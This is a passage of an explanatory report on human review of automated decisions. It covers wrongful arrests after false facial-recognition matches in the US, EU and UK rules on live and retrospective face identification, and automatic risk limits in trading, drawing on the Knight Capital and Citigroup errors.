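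In Angela Lipps's case, the officers compared the wrong picture. US Marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained over a bank fraud. She says she had never been to Fargo. She spent more than five months in custody before her release in December, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*.

Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search while investigating a similar fraud. They put the photographs on the suspects' fake identity cards through their own software, which produced Lipps's name. The Fargo detectives asked for the result and wrongly assumed that the search had also covered surveillance pictures of the person who carried out the fraud. Fargo's police chief later explained that the photograph on a fake card does not necessarily show the person using it.

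The software may even have been right that the face on the card was hers. If so, even a careful comparison of the card with her photograph would not have exposed the mistake. Asking where the picture came from would have exposed it, and checking whether she had been in North Dakota might have too. Her lawyers say that the Fargo police skipped such basic steps. A judge reviewed the warrant application, but that kind of review depends heavily on what the detective puts in the application.

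West Fargo police had the same match that led Fargo police to arrest Lipps, but they charged nobody because their detectives thought the evidence insufficient. They were investigating a different incident, so the rest of their evidence may have differed. Fargo's chief has since barred his officers from using other departments' face recognition and ordered training. Lipps's lawsuit alleges that the police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroboration, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*.

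### The known cases in the United States

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. In eight of these cases, they name a reason the police should have doubted the match.

| Person | Police who made the arrest or sought the warrant | Date of arrest | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results |
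| Michael Oliver | Detroit, Michigan | July 2019 | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, Michigan | January 2020 | None given |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | June 2021 | Lived in Oklahoma |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, Missouri | August 2021 | None given |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | None given |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | Lived far from the crime |
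| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, Michigan | February 2023 | Eight months pregnant |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 | None given |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | August 2024 | Lived far from the crime |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix, Arizona | October 2024 | None given |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | April 2025 | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
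| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | Lived in Tennessee |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida | August 2025 | None given |

The list is incomplete. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024. By June 2026, the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition match* counted 15 people.

Dillon's case is the clearest example of investigators having time to check a match and not using it. In December 2023, an investigator phoned him about an attempt to lure a child, which had happened more than 300 miles from his home. He denied any involvement. Officers arrested him eight months later, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. His lawyers at the ACLU of Florida say that a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his car near the scene. That was a reason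 to keep investigating, although he could have travelled some other way.

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over withdrawals from bank branches in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. All three police departments had got her name from the same search, so their shared suspicion was weaker evidence than it might have looked. The detectives compared the photographs themselves but did not check whether she had been in Maryland. Her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, could have helped clear her.

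### Why a second look at the pictures adds little

Because a face search ranks people by resemblance, a wrong match is usually a lookalike. An officer who then compares the two faces is checking for the same resemblance, so a false match is likely to pass. The officer also has to work with the same blur, shadow or awkward angle, and usually knows the software's result. Hiding that result would solve only the last of these problems.

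In a hypothetical example, a candidate is equally likely to be the right or the wrong person. An officer who compares the pictures accepts 95% of right candidates but also 60% of wrong ones, because the wrong ones are lookalikes. The officer's acceptance raises the chance that the candidate is the right person from 50% to about 61%.

Most of the lookalikes that fooled the first officer will also fool a second officer who looks at the same pictures. If the second officer agrees with the first on every correct candidate and on 90% of the wrong ones, their agreement raises the chance that the match is correct only to about 64%.

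Now suppose the police check the candidate's bank records and find that somebody used the card in person near the candidate's home, 100 miles from the crime, when it took place. Such a record might exist for half of innocent people but only 1% of guilty ones, who could have lent somebody the card. Finding one cuts the chance that the candidate is guilty from 64% to about 3%. If the police find no such record, the chance rises to about 78%.

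The bank record is much more useful because its errors are unrelated to the candidate's face. A lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have a misleading card payment. An alibi, a phone's location or a fingerprint from the scene is also independent of the face match. A person who approves an AI agent's command after reading only the agent's description of it similarly lacks independent evidence.

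A line-up is only a partly independent check. The software did not use the witness's memory of the culprit, but that memory is of the same appearance. If the police put the software's lookalike among people who look less like the culprit, the witness will probably pick the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups that a face search had tainted in this way.

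US courts have begun to consider what counts as corroboration. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective in his case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reported. He also saw good reason to think the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

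In August 2025, however, another federal judge had dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer. A carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up after the face search, and the judge found that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked sufficient grounds for the warrant, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The facts of the two cases differ, but together they suggest that a line-up may satisfy a court even when it adds little independent evidence. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams now bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up.

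### Whether the officer's final decision is a safeguard

Police forces respond to criticism of face recognition by saying that officers make the final decision. The Metropolitan Police says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every live alert before anyone acts on it. Thames Valley Police says that Choudhury's arrest was based on its officers' own visual assessment.

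A person did decide in each of these cases, but that does not show how often officers reject a wrong match. In the early trials, they rejected at most 16 of 30 wrong matches before trying to stop the person, and in the Met's recent figures at most four of ten. These are worthwhile reductions, but they leave many errors for a later check. In live use, the identity check has caught them quickly. In Choudhury's case, the officers' assessment was the check that failed.

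The officers' checks also did not cause the fall in false alerts, because the Met counts these alerts whether or not anybody stops the person. From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of its alerts were false, according to Holgate and Farbey, compared with about 0.5% over the following year. The Met raised its match threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, which probably explains much of the fall.

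None of this establishes that retrospective searches lead to more wrongful arrests per search or per match than live ones. The ACLU's list does not include the number of searches US police ran or the number of arrests that followed. It also omits false candidates whom operators and investigators correctly discarded, because those people never became cases, and people who never learned that a face search had led the police to them. The Maryland police, for example, did not tell the court about the search when they applied for a warrant for Kimberlee Williams.

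Live stops are better documented because the Met logs every alert and publishes the outcomes, though it compiles the figures itself. Detention times are also hard to compare because most of the live evidence comes from Britain and most of the known retrospective errors come from the United States, where Williams spent part of her six months waiting to be transferred from one state to another. Choudhury's 10 hours are a fairer comparison with Thompson's half hour, but these are only two cases.

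## Scanning crowds and searching archives under the law

A face match can do harm even when it is right. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in London, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, according to the Home Office. They arrested seven for breaching civil orders or the rules on registration. The other 79 had apparently done nothing to justify an arrest. Many people would accept stopping sex offenders this way, but the same cameras can pick out anyone the police put on a list, and more accurate software would find more of those people.

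### What people lose when the match is correct

People in a crowd are mostly anonymous because few people nearby know their names. Live scanning ends this anonymity for anyone on the watchlist. Everyone else loses it only briefly, at least under the Met's policy. Holgate and Farbey report that the software deletes these people's face data at once and blurs their faces on the officers' screens.

A search of recorded images can affect very few people or very many. When an investigator compares one picture of an unknown person with a database, nobody else in the footage needs to be identified. But police can also start with a known face and look for it in stored footage. The software then has to measure every face in the footage, so it processes bystanders just as a live camera does.

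Searching stored footage also lets police reconstruct a person's past movements. A live alert gives one place and time, but a search across many cameras could show that somebody visited a clinic on Tuesday, a mosque on Friday and a union office the week after, and who was walking beside them. Police could build a similar record from live alerts only for people already on the watchlist, whereas stored footage also covers people nobody was interested in when they were filmed.

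The reach of such a search grows with the amount of storage. Suppose a city has 100 cameras and keeps footage for 30 days. One search can then cover 3,000 camera-days, whereas five live cameras used for a day cover five. If the city keeps the footage for 60 days, each search can cover 6,000 camera-days without a single new camera. (The figures are invented.)

Fear of identification may also keep people away from protests. The effect depends on what people believe the police are doing, so a marked van beside the route may deter more people than a hidden archive. People who see the van can go home, but once they have been filmed they cannot avoid a later search of the footage. The effect is hard to measure because people who stay at home leave no record of having wanted to come.

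In one Russian case, police seem to have used both methods on the same man. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures posted online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of live cameras. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. Police had identified the right man, but in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights still found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

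### The EU's line between "real-time" and "post" identification

The EU's AI Act has much stricter rules for live identification than for later searches. Under Article 5(1)(h), police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
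- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions for using any of these exceptions. A member state must first pass a law that allows the use. The police must then assess how the use would affect fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. They may not arrest somebody solely because the system produced a match.

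The Act classes searches of recorded material, which it calls "post" identification, as high-risk but allows them under certain conditions. Article 26(10) requires authorisation when police search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. They can get it beforehand or within 48 hours of starting, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. The article sets no minimum seriousness for the crime. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption probably covers a large share of routine work, such as comparing a CCTV picture of a burglar with custody photographs.

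Police will still have to record each use. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person.

Delay separates the two kinds of identification. According to recital 17, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system works in real time if it identifies people "instantaneously, near-instantaneously or in any event without significant delay". Police therefore cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay. The Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

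That test suits a shopper who walks past a camera and disappears better than it suits a march. Marchers leave the camera's view within a minute but stay together for hours, so police could search the recording half an hour later and still make arrests at the closing rally. The legal boundary depends mainly on the time to output, but whether a marcher gets to finish the march also depends on the time to action.

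A court might reject such a tactic because of *Recital 95*, which the European Commission publishes in its guide to the Act. Under this recital, police should not use the rules for later searches to get around the ban on live ones, or use later searches for "indiscriminate surveillance". They should limit each search to particular people, places and periods, and to a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. Recitals help courts interpret the Act's articles but do not create enforceable duties by themselves.

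Searches from an officer's phone are harder to classify. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance. A search may therefore fall outside both sets of rules if the person knowingly poses for the officer's photograph, but the ban could apply if the officer photographs a marcher from across the street and searches at once.

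Article 14(5) also bars anyone from acting on a match, from live or later identification, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both have to agree, unlike the two reviewers in the Met's Romford trials. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police if they consider it disproportionate. The check also doesn't protect people who are matched correctly. If the woman in the picture did attend the march, two careful officers will confirm it, and her useful protection is a judge who can refuse the search.

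### Which duties apply now

The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025. The rules for later searches and the two-person check do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14(5) and 26(10). The amending law left the ban in place and, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force.

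Until December 2027, police who search recordings need no authorisation under the AI Act. They still have to follow the EU directive on police data, which allows them to identify people biometrically only where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it. The authorisation requirement could apply later to older software, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply.

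### One demonstration, filmed today and searched next week

Suppose 10,000 people march through an EU capital on a Saturday, one of them breaks a shop window, and the police film the whole event. The table compares four things the police might do.

| Police action | Faces the software processes | AI Act rules now | AI Act rules from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the march live for wanted people | Everyone who passes the cameras | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
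| Search a database next week for the window-breaker's name | One marcher, compared with everyone on file | No authorisation needed | No authorisation needed for a first identification |
| Trace a named suspect through all the footage next week | Everyone in the footage | No authorisation needed | Authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours |
| Try to name every marcher next week | Everyone in the footage, compared with everyone on file | No specific prohibition | Prohibited if untargeted and unconnected with a crime or threat |

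The rule against naming every marcher may protect them less than it appears to, because the police could cite the broken window as the connection with a crime. They would still have to persuade a court that identifying 10,000 people was strictly necessary to find one suspect.

The Act's drafters justified the stricter rules for live use by its immediate effects and the limited opportunity to check or correct a match. Evidence from Britain and the United States only partly supports the point about correction, since officers have usually cleared up false live alerts within minutes, while some people wrongly matched in later searches spent months in jail. The immediate effect is a better argument. If police recognise a speaker on her way to the stage, they can prevent the speech, whereas an arrest the following week may only punish her for it and frighten others.

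Supporters of the ban also object that live scanning takes in everyone present, as it does at the march. When police trace a suspect through the recordings, they also scan everyone else who appears in them.

Before the Act became law, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued in their Joint Opinion 5/2021 that a system's intrusiveness does not always depend on whether it works in real time. They expected later identification of people at a political protest to have a significant chilling effect, and they called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. The digital rights organisations EDRi and CDT Europe have also criticised the idea that delay makes identification less harmful.

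Daragh Murray, who co-wrote the study of the Met's early trials, has since called retrospective face recognition a "step change" in what surveillance can do. Police already have access to large amounts of CCTV footage, and the software makes it searchable by person. A marcher might see no van and receive no notice of the search. The police could search for her years later, after a new government had banned the group she marched with. Each possible future use gives the authorities a reason to keep the footage.

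This argument is strong against tracing people through the footage or trying to name the whole crowd, but much weaker against searching for the window-breaker's name, which uses one face and need not identify anyone else at the march. Requiring deletion would also address the critics' concern about storage, and would be simpler than rules on searching. If the police had to delete footage of the march within 48 hours, except for the part showing the broken window, most of the searches in the table would be impossible a week later.

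Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, has argued against a blanket ban on live use. His *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) recommends "proportionate, evidence-based, and context-sensitive" rules, with general safeguards in a statute and the details in secondary legislation. The march example can support his position. Suppose the police have intelligence that a man wanted for a stabbing will be there. If they scan only for his face and delete everyone else's data immediately, they learn less about the other marchers than they would by tracing a suspect through the footage later. They may also catch him before he hurts somebody else.

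The Home Office reports 173 arrests from fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It does not estimate how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway.

The EU's exceptions could already allow a search for the man wanted for the stabbing, so Gikay and the ban's supporters disagree less about this case than about the starting point. Police may not try a new live use under a ban with exceptions until lawmakers approve it, whereas under a general permission with limits they may try it until somebody shows that it breaks the rules. It also matters what counts as targeted. A watchlist with one name is targeted, and one with thousands of names is much less so, but either way the cameras scan all 10,000 marchers.

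In this example, the delay greatly affects whether police can disrupt the march, but it is a poor predictor of how many marchers they can identify.

### The High Court's judgment on live use in London

The AI Act does not apply to British police, and Britain has no statute specifically on face recognition. Courts have instead judged police policies under human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, because the force's rules left officers too much choice over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

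Shaun Thompson, whom the Met had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, made a similar argument against the Met's September 2024 policy. They accepted that the police had the power to use live face recognition, but argued that the policy did not restrict officers enough to count as law, because officers could in practice set up cameras in almost any busy part of London.

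The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live use in three situations: at crime hotspots and places linked to missing people, in security operations for major events and important infrastructure, and at locations where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The judges found that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and senior approval, made decisions under the policy very different from one officer acting on a hunch.

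The judges accepted that scanning a protest could interfere with free expression and assembly. They gave weight to the policy's requirement that whoever authorises a deployment must consider whether it would deter lawful protest, and can refuse or change the plan. If the imaginary march took place in London, the march alone would not be a reason to use live cameras, but a route through a crime hotspot might be.

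The judgment left several questions unanswered, which Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, attributes to the narrow way the claimants framed their case. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the benefits justified scanning so many people. The Met scanned 4.2 million faces in a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

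The judges also refused to admit reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, on how much of London the policy covered. The claimants saw wide coverage as evidence that the rules did not really restrict the police, but the judges thought the breadth of a power did not decide whether clear rules governed it. Both could be right about the facts, because a clear rule can still allow cameras across most of a city.

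The case also concerned only live use. A search of the march's footage the following week would fall outside the policy the court examined.

When the court ruled that the policy was lawful, Big Brother Watch announced that Thompson was seeking to appeal and began raising money to fund the appeal. The ruling stands unless an appeal succeeds.

### The UK government's plan for a statute

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace the current patchwork of rules with a specific law. In its response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office proposes powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use these technologies. A new independent body would monitor them and, the Home Office says, could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The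 government would also write a binding code of practice and require independent tests for bias.

The announcement of the plan contains no separate rules for live, retrospective and officer-initiated searches. Its main rule on when police may use face recognition is that use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", meaning that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. This makes sense for a live camera but has no obvious meaning for a search of last month's footage, since the person need not still be in the area. It also fits searches on an officer's phone badly, because officers often use them to identify somebody without having a particular wanted person in mind.

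Even for live cameras, the rule may not restrict much. At the Met's rate of about one true alert per 1,500 faces, cameras could find six or seven people on the watchlist in a crowd of 10,000. A march might have fewer wanted people than the places the Met usually chooses, but police could still say that some "could be present" in almost any large crowd. A limit based on the seriousness of the offence would restrict them more. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use live cameras to find somebody with an unpaid parking fine. However, the announcement does not set a threshold.

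Civil liberties groups had asked for rules on all three kinds of search. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) favours a law closer to the EU's. The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) wants officers to have reasonable suspicion before they stop a person and scan their face. That would protect the person stopped in a way that a rule about wanted people in the area does not.

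In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed several gaps. The government has yet to explain how it will define necessity and proportionality, which rules will be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the new body will have enough money. He also expects face recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. Police could use such equipment to scan people live and keep the footage for later, so a law written mainly for camera vans would soon fail to cover much of what police do.

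The government intends to put the details in a Police Reform Bill, which Webster was still waiting to see in mid-November. Three days after his statement, Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to the Met's announcement that 100 of its officers were trying out handheld face recognition on London's streets.

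## Automatic limits in trading, where people react too late

A police officer who receives a live face recognition alert has at least a few moments to question it. An automated trading program can make thousands of trades in that time, so firms and exchanges rely on limits that take effect automatically.

### How an automated order reaches the market

A customer or trader usually enters a purchase or sale as one instruction, called the parent order. A program splits it into smaller child orders, decides when and where to send each one, and passes them to exchanges, whose computers match buyers with sellers. Large orders need to be split because selling everything at once would push the price down before the sale was complete.

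A person can approve the parent order but not every child order. When the US broker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program in 2012, the program made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, which is too fast for a person to check each one. Approving the parent orders would not have helped either, because they were correct.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

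The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight updated its order router to take part. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed the mistake. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

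When trading began, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded so it could stop when a parent order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

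The router turned 212 small customer orders into trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

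Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The router continued trading while the technology team looked for the fault. The team then went back to the earlier software, often a sensible remedy, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The earlier software contained the defect, so this switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

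Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do rather than detecting the problem. It had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### What a two-minute limit would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If a limit had stopped the router after two minutes, and the loss had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $20 million and saved about $440 million.

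The loss probably did not build up evenly. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so its own trades were pushing prices against it. If the loss per share grew in proportion to the number of shares Knight held, the total loss would grow with the square of the time. Knight would then have lost $460 million × (2 ÷ 45)², or about $0.9 million, in two minutes. Under either assumption, the limit would have prevented more than 95% of the loss.

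A dollar limit could have worked even faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total size of positions in the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to the router. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. That limit might have been too tight for an account with several uses, but a $100 million limit would still have stopped the router in about 41 seconds.

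### What carries over to AI

Knight's router was conventional software that followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the case is not evidence of how often AI models make mistakes. But it shows how much damage a fast system can do when it repeats an error and only people can stop it, and this danger is the same however the software produces its outputs.

A limit on the total position works even when staff don't know what caused the error. This may make it even more useful with an AI model, where staff might not find a faulty line of code to remove. Testing beforehand is also likely to cover less of what the model might do. A simple retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter in Power Peg, but a learning model may respond badly to conditions that nobody thought to test.

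A trading firm can add up its positions in dollars, second by second, and set a limit on the total. Many other uses of AI lack this advantage. For example, there is no obvious common unit for adding up the actions of an AI agent that sends emails, edits files and deletes records.

### Checks on each order and Citigroup's 711 warnings

Before an order leaves a firm, software can reject it for being too large or too far from the market price. These checks catch many typing errors with almost no delay, but they don't catch large numbers of orders that are each within the limits. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a check on order size would probably have passed them. Knight had a price check, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

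Some checks are hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and others are soft blocks, which show a warning the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's London business had both on 2 May 2022, when a trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. This created an order worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

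A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 to calculate the figure the trader checked. That figure was minus 58 million, as the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.

The software then listed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, counts 65 of these as hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 together without scrolling down. The warning about the order's total value might have been the most useful, but it contained no figure because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that gave the total as about $196 billion.

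| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| Trading algorithm refused | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The sale coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss could have been much larger, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the rest of the day. In nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. The long delay before most of the sales gave the other controls and the trader time to act.

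Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important block, a hard limit on the total value of an order. The New York desk had one, set at $4 billion. With that limit, the software would have rejected the whole order. Citigroup added it in London 11 days later.

The new limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken order for $3 billion could pass it. Because a limit has to leave room for the largest genuine order, it reduces the severity of errors more than their number.

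### Exposure limits and the kill switch

An exposure limit applies to a firm's total position, including orders sent but not yet completed. It can stop a series of small orders like Knight's, but only after the firm's position has reached the limit. It also depends on an up-to-date count of that position. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting in the market.

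A firm's software can also count repetitions and, after a set number, disable the trading program until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This limit would have suited Knight's fault well, because each mistaken order repeated one that the router had already completed.

A kill switch cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. It cannot reverse completed trades, and someone often has to decide to use it. At Citigroup, the trader noticed the error more than ten minutes after trading began, when a risk screen showed a rapidly growing bet against European shares. The trader then needed about three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the order.

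Two teams should have raised the alarm sooner. The desk that normally watched these orders had handed that job to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

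These teams needed fewer, more informative alerts. A single alert showing that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares would probably have been harder to miss than 284 alerts about separate orders.

### Exchange pauses and the crash of 6 May 2010

An exchange can pause trading when prices move too fast, whichever firm is responsible. Such a pause is often called a circuit breaker. One took effect during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

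That afternoon, a fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. More buyers then came forward, and the price stabilised and began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

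The pause gave other people and programs a chance to buy. That was apparently enough, even though the pause did not stop the program. A pause would have helped a firm in Knight's position much less, because a faulty router would have started again as soon as trading resumed.

The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares were beginning a second collapse at about the same time, with some trading for less than a penny and others for $100,000, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. These prices were stub quotes, placeholders that nobody expects to trade at and that firms post to meet a requirement to offer both a buying and a selling price.

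Price bands address this by preventing trades outside a set range around recent prices. In August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price bands for overnight trading, under the national plan that US markets use for extreme price movements.

### Cancelling trades and reviewing them later

If a mistaken trade gets through, an exchange may still cancel it. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their level shortly before, according to the final findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. (The CFTC regulates US futures markets.)

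Under a cut-off like this, similar people get very different results. Suppose two investors sold shares that had been worth $40 a few minutes earlier. The one who sold at $15, a fall of 62.5%, got the shares back. The one who sold at $17 lost $23 a share because a fall of 57.5% did not qualify.

Cancelling a trade can also harm someone who did nothing wrong. If an investor bought shares at $15 and resold them at $38, and only the purchase was cancelled, they would owe shares they did not have and might need to pay $40 each for them. Traders who fear this have a reason not to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. A trade is therefore only partly reversible, and it becomes less so as people make further decisions that depend on it.

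Cancelling trades did not save Knight or Citigroup from heavy losses. A mistaken trade close to the normal price would not qualify for cancellation under a cut-off like the one used in 2010, however many such trades a firm made.

The last layer is surveillance, in which staff and software examine the records for manipulation and errors. This happens too late to prevent the original loss, but it can prevent later ones if the firm draws a broad enough lesson. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and the router failed ten months later.

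### What US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted the US rule on these controls, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, before Knight's failure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those who let customers use that access. The wording in the table comes from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

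The EU's equivalent, known as RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

| Stage | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order reaches the market | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an unsuitable price or size, or look like duplicates | Test programs away from live trading and set limits before using them; block orders by price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages |
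| During trading | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds; disable a program after a set number of repeats; have a kill switch |
| Afterwards | Review the controls every year, with certification by the chief executive | Check trading records against those of exchanges and others; produce surveillance alerts by the next trading day; assess the controls every year |

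The EU rules are more detailed about what happens during trading. The trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to that trader must both watch the program. Each year the firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring screen became unreliable when volumes rose.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges themselves to have arrangements for managing volatile prices, suspending a member's access and cancelling trades.

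A rule's effectiveness depends on how well the firm understands its own systems. Knight's compliance staff concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied Rule 15c3-5. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

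The US rule may soon change slightly. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports a proposal to abolish several other trading rules and amend Rule 15c3-5 to match. The amendments appear to change the rule's references to one of the rules that would be abolished, not its limits on orders.

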